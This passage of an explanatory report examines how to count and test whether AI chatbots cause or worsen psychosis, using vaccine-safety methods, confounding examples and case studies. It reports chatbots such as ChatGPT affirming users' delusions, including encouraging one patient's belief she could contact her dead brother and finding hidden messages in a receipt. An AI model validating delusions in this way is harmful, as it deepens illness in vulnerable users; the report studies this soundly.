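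A specificity of 99.95% is hard to achieve. For comparison, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested an AI classifier on an unrelated task, deciding whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its specificity was 96.8%. At that specificity, a system would wrongly flag about 32,000 people per million healthy ChatGPT users. OpenAI's system must be far more specific, since it flagged 700 people per million in all.

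Measuring such a high specificity is also hard. A test on 94 healthy people would probably produce no false alarms whether the true figure was 99.95% or 99.93%. Clinicians would have to check roughly 50,000 users who were not ill to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Even then, the result might not apply to other users. Novelists, people playing fantasy games and members of small religions write things that could look delusional, and a test that included few of them would make the system seem more specific than it is.

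It would be easier to check only the users whom the system flags. If clinicians read the conversations of 700 flagged users and found convincing signs of psychosis or mania in 200, the company would know that about 500 were false alarms without estimating the specificity. It would still need to look for missed cases among everyone else, and clinicians can judge less reliably from a conversation than from meeting the person. But publishing the proportion of flagged users who showed convincing signs would make the 0.07% much easier to interpret.

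The same correction applies to Anthropic's 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is reassuring about large errors, but a model that rated every moderate conversation as severe would also be within one level each time. Correcting the estimate requires the share of conversations below the severe level that the model rated as severe. The first screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the final figures slightly too low.

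A classifier that misses most cases causes the opposite problem, an undercount. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present in automated transactions. If such a judge flags one transaction in ten, the true share of faulty transactions might be three to six times as high, although the paper presents this as a rough illustration. If it flags none, there could still be many faults. A company that reported almost no signs of psychosis among its users would therefore have to show that its system could detect those signs.

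### Comparing the numbers

The table below lists the main figures. "Too low" and "too high" are relative to the actual number of cases that fit each study's own definition.

| Source | What counts as a case | Cases | Denominator | Period | Rate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Line reports | Delusions described by a user or someone close | 102 | Unknown | Reports sent August 2025 to February 2026 | None | No rate possible |
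| Alexander, loose | Signs of "AI psychosis" noticed by an acquaintance | 77 | 623,400 people (assumed) | Up to August 2025 | 1 in 8,100 | Either way |
| Alexander, strict | Apparent new psychosis with no known risk factor | About 7 | 623,400 people (assumed) | Up to August 2025 | 1 in 89,000 | Either way, with very few cases |
| Danish records | Any potential harm to mental health | 38 | About 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 1 in 1,400 | Probably too low |
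| Danish records | Worsened delusions | 11 | About 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 1 in 4,900 | Probably too low |
| Vanderbilt records | Psychosis that chatbot use made worse | 28 | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | 1 in 7,700 | Probably too low |
| Survey of clinicians | Having treated a patient whom AI had influenced | 31 | 93 clinicians | Up to early 2026 | 1 in 3 clinicians | Probably too high |
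| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Not published | Weekly ChatGPT users | One week in 2025 | 1 in 1,400 | Either way |
| Anthropic, potential | Severe potential to distort beliefs | About 1,140 | 1.5 million conversations | 12 to 19 December 2025 | 1 in 1,300 | Either way |
| Anthropic, actual | Signs that a user adopted a distorted belief | About 720 | 1.5 million conversations | 12 to 19 December 2025 | 1 in 2,100 | Either way, though the researchers think too low |

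Alexander's loose estimate, usually quoted as 1 in 8,000, and Vanderbilt's rate of 1 in 7,700 don't independently confirm each other, because they measure different things. Alexander's estimate is for ordinary people whom his readers know, is meant to cover about one year, and includes people who merely became eccentric. Vanderbilt's rate is for people already receiving mental health care, covers more than three years, and includes only cases with a recorded psychotic disorder.

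If both studies had accurately counted the same thing, their rates should have been far apart, because psychosis is much more common among mental health patients than in the general population. In an invented town of 80,000 people, Alexander's rate would mean ten cases of AI-associated psychosis a year. If 8,000 residents receive mental health care and five of the ten cases are among them, the rate among patients would be 5 in 8,000, or 1 in 1,600, in a single year. Vanderbilt found a rate about a fifth as high over more than three years.

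The near match therefore suggests that the two studies disagree. Alexander's readers may have counted many people whom no psychiatrist would call psychotic, Vanderbilt's doctors may have missed most of the cases among their patients, or both. The match also depends on Alexander's guess that each reader has 150 acquaintances. If he had assumed 75, his estimate would have been 1 in 4,000, and the two figures would not have been close.

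## Comparing the count with what would happen anyway

Even a perfect count of people who became psychotic while using a chatbot would include many who would have become ill without one. Vaccine safety officials have the same problem whenever millions of people receive a vaccine within a few months, because some of them will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. The officials use observed-versus-expected analysis, which compares the number of cases after an exposure with the number that would have occurred anyway.

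### Expected cases after a flu vaccine

When countries began to vaccinate against pandemic H1N1 flu, Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009), in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*, worked out how many illnesses would follow the injections by chance. The calculation is a multiplication:

expected cases = people exposed × background rate × length of the risk period

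The risk period is the time after an exposure when the exposure could plausibly cause the illness. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, the British background rate was 1.87 cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). Ten million people would therefore have 187 cases in a year, including about 21.5 in the six weeks after an injection, even if the vaccine were harmless. They could also expect between five and six sudden deaths in those six weeks.

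Israel interrupted its flu vaccination campaign in 2006 after four people died within 24 hours of an injection. All four were at high risk because of their age and existing illnesses. More than 1 in 1,000 people like them died each week, and a later analysis estimated that 20 deaths would occur within a day of vaccination even if the vaccine caused none, so four deaths were no sign of danger. The count was probably lower than 20 because doctors did not report most of the deaths, or because people close to death seldom go for a flu injection.

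Analysts divide the observed number of cases by the expected number. *How does observed versus expected analysis work* explains that the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's vaccine regulator, sees a safety signal when the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is at least 1. If 40 people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome when 21.5 were expected, the ratio would be 1.9, with an interval of about 1.3 to 2.5, which would be a signal. With 25 cases, the interval would be about 0.8 to 1.7, so the excess could be due to chance.

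### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

Sometimes the excess is real. Finland began using the H1N1 vaccine Pandemrix in October 2009, and within months doctors saw an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes extreme daytime sleepiness. Narcolepsy was not among the conditions the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had encouraged countries to watch for.

*AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* (Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues, 2012) covered all of the roughly 916,000 children in Finland born between 1991 and 2005, three-quarters of whom had received the vaccine. Before the vaccination campaign, this age group had 0.79 cases of narcolepsy per 100,000 person-years. At that rate, the vaccinated children would have had about 4 cases by mid-August 2010, but they had 46. Their rate was 12.7 times that of unvaccinated children, or one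 extra case per 16,000 vaccinated children.

To rule out an effect of publicity, the researchers stopped counting on 15 August 2010, the day before the possible link reached the news, and dated each case from the first recorded visit about sleepiness instead of relying on parents' memories. A general rise in narcolepsy, perhaps from the flu itself, did not explain the cases either. If unvaccinated children had developed narcolepsy as often as vaccinated ones after the campaign began, about 21 of them would have developed it by August, but only one did.

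This excess was easy to see because narcolepsy is rare in children. New psychotic disorders in adults are more than 30 times as common. If Pandemrix had caused the same 42 extra cases of an illness that common, the researchers would have expected 136 cases and observed 178, a ratio of 1.3 instead of more than 11.

They could also have missed a smaller effect. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy*, another Finnish study, found no increase in people aged 20 or over. English researchers later found nine times the risk in adults, or 0.6 extra cases per 100,000 doses, according to *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*. At that rate, Finland's 1.9 million vaccinated adults would have had only about 11 extra cases.

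### How many chatbot users would become psychotic anyway

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) gives the most comprehensive estimate of the background rate of psychosis. It pooled 44 estimates for adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). A more recent meta-analysis, *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* (2022), covers fewer countries and excludes psychosis that occurs as part of depression or mania.

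If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 developed psychosis at the average rate, they would have about 212,800 first episodes a year, or 4,100 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. The confidence interval is 176,000 to 254,000 a year. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. That would raise the expected number to about 319,000 a year.

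OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania includes people who have been ill for years, so it would be a mistake to subtract these 4,100 weekly first episodes from it. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the Vanderbilt study, makes a similar mistake when it describes its rate of 0.013% as converging with OpenAI's 0.07%. The Vanderbilt rate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users in one week.

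### Adjusting the expected number

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the average. Other rates that Jongsma and colleagues report show that it matters more whether the average applies to chatbot users.

| Background rate used | New cases per 100,000 person-years | First episodes a year among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 26.6 | 212,800 |
| People aged 18 to 24 in a multinational study | 44.2 | 353,600 |
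| People aged 60 to 64 in the same study | 5.5 | 44,000 |
| Santiago, Spain (lowest estimate) | 6.3 | 50,400 |
| United States (highest estimate) | 90.0 | 720,000 |

If ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, the expected number should be higher. It also depends on how many users are men, because men develop psychotic disorders about 1.4 times as often as women. Adjusting for country is harder, because 79% of the studies Jongsma and colleagues found were from Europe and only two were from Africa. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), meanwhile, describes a user base that is becoming more global.

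Some of the variation between places comes from how researchers count. For psychotic disorders other than those that occur with depression or mania, studies of people who contacted a particular service gave a pooled rate of 17.4, while studies using registers of a whole health system gave 90.9. Registers include more patients, but diagnosis codes can be wrong. Black and colleagues cite a review of American hospital data in which 14% of the recorded cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome were definite and 31% were not cases. Researchers should therefore take the observed and expected counts from the same kind of source.

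The two numbers also need the same case definition. *Lessons Learned on Observed-to-Expected Analysis Using Spontaneous Reports During Mass Vaccination* (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who worked for EMA, describes an analysis of vasculitis, or inflamed blood vessels, after Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine. The analysis was inconclusive because the diagnosis codes covered too many kinds of vasculitis, which made the background rate too high. Experts who read the individual reports still found enough evidence to list one kind as a side effect. If chatbots mainly cause sudden grandiose delusions, a comparison with all psychotic disorders could be inconclusive for the same reason.

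The average of 26.6 also leaves out relapses. Eleven of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had been psychotic before. Judging whether chatbots caused more relapses than usual would require the relapse rate among people who already have a psychotic disorder, which is much higher.

Exposure is harder to measure for a chatbot than for a vaccine, which is given on a known date in a known dose. A weekly ChatGPT user is exposed all year, and someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot all night. Counting only the heaviest 1% of users, or 8 million people, would reduce the expected number to about 2,100 first episodes a year. That figure is more useful, although heavy users may have had a higher risk to begin with.

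Chatbot use has also changed over time. In the Vanderbilt study, doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them. A fair expected number would account for how many patients used chatbots each month, which the records do not include.

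The largest adjustment is for people the count misses, because the expected number includes everyone who would get a diagnosis. Without it, dividing the Human Line Project's 102 reports of delusions by the roughly 106,000 first episodes expected in the same six months gives a ratio of about 0.001. Taken literally, that would mean chatbots prevent nearly all psychosis.

When the records are complete, the usual error is a false alarm. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested the method on vaccine data and found that unadjusted comparisons missed fewer than 10% of real effects but, in some scenarios, raised false alarms in up to 100% of cases. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate from a doctor's visit, brought false alarms down to about half. A modest excess in such an analysis is therefore not cause for alarm by itself.

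### Masley's argument

In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (June 2025), the writer Andy Masley argued that the press was reporting cases he would expect among a billion users of any product. He estimated that up to 18 million people worldwide, or about 1 in 444, have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and are prone to religious delusions. At that rate, if a billion people use chatbots every week, up to about 2.25 million of them are prone to such delusions. He then assumed, based on a headline, that 10,000 people believed a chatbot was God. That would be 1 in 100,000 users, a rate he did not find surprising.

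Masley compares chatbots to YouTube, where he would not be surprised if thousands of users thought God was speaking to them through recommended videos. He also suggests that reports grew in April and May 2025 because ChatGPT's weekly users doubled around then. He calls his numbers very rough guesses.

The background rate of new psychosis supports part of his argument. If chatbots featured in 1 in 100 of the 212,800 first episodes expected in a year, but caused none of them, there would be more than 2,000 such cases. Journalists have reported far fewer, so the press stories alone can't show that chatbots cause psychosis.

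Masley's comparison doesn't show that chatbots have no effect. His 2.25 million is the number of users who are prone to religious delusions, but he needed the number who would have had one at that time without a chatbot. Even if he had assumed a million believers instead of 10,000, they would have fit within the 2.25 million, so his comparison could hardly have revealed a harmful effect. A harmful product is also most likely to harm vulnerable people. For example, the risk of narcolepsy depends strongly on a particular gene variant, but that did not make the Finnish cases a coincidence.

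Masley thinks people who developed delusions with ChatGPT would probably have found similar material through Google. That may well be true of some of them, but nobody can know how many without a comparison group. Growth in users is a good explanation for a doubling of cases, but not for a larger rise.

### How a large background can hide an effect

A high background rate can also make a real effect hard to detect. Suppose ChatGPT caused one extra case of psychosis per 100,000 users a year. Among 800 million users, that would be 8,000 extra cases a year. This would be a serious harm, but it would raise the total by only 3.8%, from 212,800 to 220,800.

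A rise of that size would probably not show up in national statistics. In a country with 10 million ChatGPT users, it would add 100 first episodes to the 2,660 expected among them, and chance alone can change such a total by about 100 from one year to the next. That is a 3.8% rise among users, and the rise among all residents would be smaller because not everyone uses ChatGPT. Psychosis rates also change for other reasons. *Disparities in the incidence and prevalence of psychotic disorders* found that between 2008 and 2017, the rate in South Korea fell by an average of 2.8% a year among men without disabilities and rose by 1.0% a year among men with disabilities.

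The H1N1 vaccines had a hidden effect of this kind. According to cme30.eu's *Meta analysis finds small excess risk of paralysis disorder*, Guillain-Barré syndrome was 2.35 times as common in the 42 days after vaccination as in a later period. That amounted to about 16 extra cases per ten million people vaccinated, fewer than the 21.5 that Black and colleagues expected by coincidence. Someone who knew only that many coincidental cases were inevitable could have dismissed the extra cases as coincidence too.

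Researchers can prepare for this by working out in advance what a real effect would look like. Before they had results from Ontario's 2009 vaccination campaign, health officials could use a background rate to predict coincidental cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario* (Deeks, Lim and colleagues, 2011) also set out to estimate how many more cases to expect if the vaccine did cause the syndrome. For chatbots, the answer depends on which users have the 8,000 extra cases. The table assumes that all users have the same background rate of 26.6.

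| Users who have all the extra cases | Number of users | Extra cases per 100,000 a year | Total rate per 100,000 | Multiple of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 million | 1 | 27.6 | 1.04 |
| Heaviest 10% | 80 million | 10 | 36.6 | 1.4 |
| Heaviest 1% | 8 million | 100 | 126.6 | 4.8 |
| Heaviest 0.1% | 800,000 | 1,000 | 1,026.6 | 39 |

If all the extra cases were among the heaviest 1% of users, a study that followed 100,000 of those heavy users for a year would find about 127 first episodes instead of the expected 27. A study of 100,000 users of all kinds would find about 28 instead of 27. Researchers would have to follow roughly 20 million people for a year to detect the smaller difference reliably, even if they knew the background rate exactly.

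Vaccine researchers have found that an average can hide an effect concentrated in one group. mRNA COVID-19 vaccines can cause inflammation of the heart, particularly in young men. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues report that the observed-versus-expected analysis suggested a link only because EMA looked at each age group and sex separately.

For chatbots, the most informative group to study is therefore people who have very long conversations, especially young adults and people with a history of psychosis. The population's average rate would be a poor comparison because heavy users may be lonelier or sleep worse than other people, and early psychosis may itself lead to heavy use. If their background rate were already 126.6 per 100,000, it would be enough to explain the result in the table.

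It would be better to compare heavy users with lighter users of the same age, sex, country and psychiatric history, and to look equally hard for psychosis in both groups. Researchers could also compare people with themselves, as the Guillain-Barré analysis did, by checking whether psychosis begins more often during a person's weeks of heavy use than during other weeks. This would control for stable differences such as family history, but not for a bereavement that led to both the heavy use and the illness.

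### The wave of patients that never came

John Torous had expected a wave of patients that never came to his clinic. He told The Harvard Gazette that psychiatrists generally are not seeing people come to hospital and say that AI caused their illness, and that he is comfortable calling AI as a catalyst of psychosis "very rare".

Whether psychiatrists would notice an increase depends on its size. Suppose a clinic sees 200 people a year in their first episode of psychosis. If chatbots doubled the rate, the clinic would have another 200 patients, and its psychiatrists would almost certainly notice. A 3.8% rise would bring seven or eight more, well within normal yearly variation. Torous's experience is good evidence against a very large rise among the kind of people who come to his clinic, but chatbots could be causing 8,000 cases a year around the world without any clinic seeing a noticeable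 increase.

A psychiatrist might still recognise a chatbot's influence in individual patients. Suppose the clinic asked all 200 about chatbots and concluded that a chatbot had set off none of their illnesses. By a statistical rule of thumb, when there are no cases among *n* people, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is 1.5%, or about 3,200 of the 212,800 first episodes a year. A clinic that did not ask every patient could rule out much less. If patients do not blame AI, that is also weak evidence that it played no part, since someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a divine mission is unlikely to complain about it.

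Psychiatric News reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, but a cluster at one hospital can be as misleading as an absence of cases at another. Black and colleagues point out that about 2% of medical practices will seem to have an unusually high rate of miscarriage after vaccination even if the vaccine is harmless. Among thousands of psychiatric clinics, some will by chance have several patients with AI-related delusions in a year, and many will have none. The clinics with several have more reason to publish.

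An absence of reports has misled researchers before. When Nohynek and colleagues published their results, they were puzzled that the United Kingdom, which had also used the Pandemrix vaccine, showed no sign of extra narcolepsy. But a study of patients at English sleep centres found that the vaccine had multiplied the risk of narcolepsy by 14 in people under 19. The vaccine caused only 1.9 extra cases per 100,000 doses, too few for most doctors ever to see one.

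## Testing whether the AI system causes the harm

If heavy chatbot users have more psychosis than similar people, researchers will still need to find out why. "Does AI cause psychosis?" combines four questions, and evidence that answers one may be useless for the others.

### Four questions about cause

A chatbot might start an episode of psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might worsen an episode that would have happened anyway. It might shape what a delusion is about without making the person more ill. Or it might have no effect, and people who are already falling ill might use chatbots more.

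| Question | What would have happened without the chatbot | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it start an episode? | The person would have stayed well | Heavy users have more first episodes than similar people, and the heavy use comes before the first symptoms |
| Does it worsen an episode? | The person would have been less ill, or ill later | Among people with similar early symptoms, those who use chatbots heavily get worse faster |
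| Does it shape the delusion? | The person would have been just as ill, with a different delusion | Ideas appear in the chatbot's messages before they appear in the user's |
| Does it attract people who are falling ill? | The illness would have been the same | Chatbot use rises after the first symptoms |

The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes for the same patient. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, retell a press account of a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. Its reply listed supposed references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies. The exchange presumably didn't start his suspicions, since he was already looking for hidden messages, but it apparently supplied some of their content. The transcript can't show whether it made his illness worse.

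Augustin and colleagues' working hypothesis is that people who once had delusions about technology may now be building delusions with it. Their definition makes this hard to test because they count a delusion as AI-associated only if the person and the chatbot built it together.

Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, doubts that chatbots often start episodes. He says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability. This claim is narrower than the magazine's answer to the title question, "probably not", because it doesn't cover vulnerable people. Many of them never become psychotic, so if a chatbot triggers an episode in one of them, it has started an illness that might otherwise never have happened.

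### Confounding and reverse causation

Confounding occurs when a third factor makes both the supposed cause and the outcome more likely. For chatbot use and psychosis, the obvious possible confounders are sleep loss, isolation and stimulant drugs. Someone who can't sleep has more hours to spend with a chatbot, and the lack of sleep may itself bring on psychosis.

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 heavy chatbot users and 10,000 light users, and the chatbot is harmless. Half of the heavy users sleep badly, but only a tenth of the light users do. Psychosis develops in 1% of bad sleepers and 0.1% of good sleepers, however much they use the chatbot. The heavy users will have 50 + 5 = 55 cases and the light users 10 + 9 = 19, so heavy use will seem to almost triple the risk. If the researchers compare heavy and light users separately among bad sleepers and among good sleepers, the difference disappears.

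But the same figures could arise if the chatbot was keeping people awake. If 4,000 of the heavy users slept badly only because they stayed up talking to it, their lost sleep would account for 36 extra cases, the whole difference between 55 and 19. Separating the good and bad sleepers would then hide a real harm. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know whether the bad sleep or the heavy use came first.

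It can be hard to tell whether an AI system caused the harm even in one patient. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes Mr A, a 41-year-old who called the police from a hotel because he thought unseen forces were targeting him for his work with AI. He had been using cannabis and, according to his father, testosterone and growth hormone. He had become psychotic after using drugs before, so the drugs alone could have caused this episode. But he was also sleeping very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI. Caldwell and Ho suspect a feedback loop, in which his symptoms made him feel he had to work more and the lost sleep made the symptoms worse.

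Isolation raises the same difficulty as sleep. Morrin and colleagues found that 57% of the Human Line reports mentioned isolation. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot for company, but an absorbing chatbot may also keep someone away from friends.

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Psychosis often begins with weeks or months of milder symptoms, when people may feel that something strange is happening and ask a chatbot to explain it. Sarma's patient takes many showers when becoming manic, so a study could use the showers to predict the mania even though they don't cause it.

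### Bradford Hill's considerations

In a 1965 lecture, the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal:

- how strong the association is
- whether different studies find it
- whether the exposure is linked to one particular disease
- whether the exposure comes first
- whether more exposure brings more disease
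- whether there is a plausible mechanism
- whether a causal explanation fits what else is known about the disease
- whether changing the exposure changes the outcome
- whether similar exposures have similar effects

He did not mean them as a checklist, and he warned against hard-and-fast rules. The only strict requirement is that the cause comes before the effect.

Counting the considerations in favour of causation would be misleading for chatbots and delusions. Doctors in several countries have described cases, a chatbot that agrees with everything could plausibly strengthen a delusion, people are known to pass delusions to one another, and heavier users may have more symptoms. All four would also hold if chatbots had no effect and people with early psychosis were drawn to them.

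A more useful question is whether each finding would be surprising if the chatbot were harmless. Heavy smokers get more lung cancer than light smokers, and this was good evidence that smoking causes cancer because early lung cancer doesn't make people smoke more. Early psychosis may well make people use chatbots more, so a higher rate of psychosis among heavy users is much weaker evidence that chatbots cause it. The strength of an association matters for a similar reason. One study found an odds ratio of 29 for tampons and toxic shock, which only an extremely powerful confounder could produce, but lack of sleep could easily produce a ratio of 2 or 3 for chatbot use and psychosis.

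### A single case: Ms A

When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they check whether the side effect goes away after the patient stops taking the drug and returns if the patient starts again. Ms A's history seems to follow this pattern, because she became psychotic while using ChatGPT, recovered in hospital, resumed using it and relapsed. But according to Augustin and colleagues, she had also stopped taking antipsychotics before she relapsed.

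Several other things changed at the same times. The table follows the case report by Pierre and colleagues.

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Long sessions with GPT-4o | Apparently none | Long sessions, by then with GPT-5 |
| Sleep | A 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Medication to help her sleep when needed | Little, because of air travel |
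| Methylphenidate, a stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Venlafaxine, an antidepressant | Taking it | Gradually reduced | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Yes | Stopped |

All five rows change between the first column and the second, and all five change back in the third. Her history therefore fits ChatGPT as the cause just as well as the stimulant or the lack of sleep. Any combination of them would fit too. If only her chatbot use had changed, the relapse would have been much stronger evidence that ChatGPT was the cause.

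The chat logs show that before the first episode, ChatGPT encouraged her belief that she could reach her dead brother. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it clearly helped the delusion to form. That seems a fair account of what shaped her delusion, although she had raised the idea of an AI version of her brother herself. Before the second episode, she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", yet she became deluded about her brother again, largely without its encouragement. The researchers accept that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot, but the first episode may have left her with a belief that needed no further encouragement.

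### A survey of young adults at risk

A survey can show whether Ms A's combination of heavy use and vulnerability is common. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed responses from 952 people, 846 of whom had used generative AI. A 21-question screening test put 241 of these users at elevated risk of psychosis and 605 at low risk. A high score means that a clinician would be more likely to find the person at risk, but it is not a diagnosis.

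People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but 22.0% of them used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group (2.56 times the odds). The share who had sessions of more than 30 minutes did not clearly differ (13.3% and 10.4%), although the paper's abstract lists long use among the differences. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to think of an AI system as a therapist (46.5% against 22.0%).

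In one of the most striking results, 17.8% of the elevated-risk group agreed that they had discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI, compared with 3.6% of the low-risk group. But the screening test also asks about unusual experiences and beliefs, so part of this association comes from overlap between the questions. Someone who thinks that other people are controlling their actions is likely to score highly on both the screening test and the questions about beliefs involving AI.

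Buck and Maheux state that symptoms may lead to AI use, AI use may affect symptoms, or something else may cause both. They surveyed everyone only once, so they could not tell which came first. Their results support the idea that chatbots attract people with early symptoms, but the percentages would have been the same if chatbots had caused those symptoms.

Surveying the same people again six months later would help. If chatbots contribute to symptoms, then among people who had low symptom scores at first, frequent users should develop more symptoms than infrequent users. If illness leads people to use chatbots more, those whose symptoms were already high should increase their use the most. Both could happen, and a bereavement between the two surveys could still increase both symptoms and chatbot use.

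### Comparing people with themselves

Frequent users differ from other people in ways that no survey can fully record. One solution is a case-crossover study, which includes only people who became ill and compares what they did just before the illness with what they did at another time. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* describes an early and influential example, in which researchers asked heart attack patients about their physical activity and compared the hour after vigorous exercise with other times.

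Suppose researchers have the chat logs of 100 patients with a first episode of psychosis. For each patient, they compare the week before the recorded onset with a control week two months earlier. The figures are invented:

| Heavy chatbot use | Patients |
|---|---|
| Only in the week before onset | 30 |
| Only in the control week | 10 |
| In both weeks | 25 |
| In neither week | 35 |

The 60 patients whose use was the same in both weeks provide no information about timing, like the pairs of friends in the toxic shock study who both used tampons. If chatbot use had nothing to do with onset, the other 40 should split about evenly. They split 30 to 10, which gives an odds ratio of 3 with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

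Stable differences such as family history cannot explain the result, and *The case-crossover design via penalized regression* points out that this is true even of stable factors nobody has thought of. Sleep and the effects of a recent break-up can differ between the two weeks, so they could still be confounders.

Early illness could also produce the whole result. Suppose chatbots are harmless and, without the illness, ten patients would have used one heavily only in the later week and ten only in the control week. The odds ratio would be 1. But if 20 more patients began to feel that strangers were watching them a few days before a doctor recorded any symptoms, and spent the rest of that week asking ChatGPT about it, the later week would have 30 such patients and the odds ratio would be 3.

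Researchers can test this by examining the week before the patient or a relative first noticed a change, such as unusual suspicion, instead of the week before a doctor recorded the illness. They would move the control week back by the same number of days.

| Week examined | Result if early illness drives use | Result if heavy use comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the recorded onset | 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0 | 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0 |
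| Before the first noticed change | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | 28 ÷ 10 = 2.8 |

A ratio that stayed near 3 would be hard to attribute to early illness, unless the illness began before anyone noticed it. A ratio that fell to 1 would suggest that the chatbot did not start these episodes, although the chatbot could still have made them worse. The 20 people who asked ChatGPT about the strangers might have recovered if it had told them to see a doctor instead of agreeing with them. Testing that would require comparing people who had similar early symptoms but received different replies.

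The growth of chatbot use causes another problem, because a later week will tend to include more heavy users than an earlier one, even among healthy people. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes a remedy called the case-time-control study, which examines the same two periods in people who did not fall ill. If 15 of them used a chatbot heavily only in the later week and 10 only in the earlier one, the trend alone would give a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the patients' odds ratio of 3 by 1.5 leaves 2. People who fell ill later can also serve as the comparison group, and they are probably more like the patients.

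*The Flares of Low back pain with Activity Research Study (FLAReS)* explains that the design works best for short-lived triggers. The design could miss a chatbot that gradually changed someone's beliefs over a year of constant use, because that person would be a heavy user in both weeks. This could be a serious gap, since the median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 Human Line reports that gave a duration.

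*An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide* applied this method to Swedish national registers to study suicide after people started taking common antidepressants. Reverse causation is a danger there too, since people often start antidepressants when their depression is getting worse. The dates needed to apply the method to chatbots may soon be available. According to UCSF Magazine, UCSF is inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs, which researchers will compare with what they know of the patients' mental health.

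### Who influences whom in a conversation

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to individual messages. It used 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of whom seem to have come from the Human Line support group. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then tested whether the chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's next messages, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted.

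A model of the conversations in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds that a user's message would endorse a delusion by about 46%. Half of any one message's influence wore off before the user's next turn was over, but the effects of repeated messages built up. In the strongest pattern, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its own next message would be delusional.

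This kind of prediction is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, but it doesn't establish that one thing causes another. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Similarly, both sides of a chat may endorse a delusion for several messages in a row because they are still on the same topic, so one side's messages could predict the other's without causing them.

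The labelling could also have created part of the effect. The language model labelled each message with the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to label the user's ambiguous answer as delusional. Most human raters disagreed with the model on about a third of the user messages it flagged as delusional. A simple check would be to label a sample of user messages without showing what the chatbot had just written.

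Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a cause must come before its effect, but that this order alone doesn't prove causation. Their results are evidence that chatbots can help keep a delusional conversation going, but not about who becomes ill, because all 19 people had apparently had delusions and had donated their logs to a study of harm.

### The timing of model releases

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes some people's exposure. When a company releases a more agreeable model, millions of users get it at once, whether or not they are falling ill. If cases rise immediately afterwards, the reason can't be that people who were already falling ill sought out the new model.

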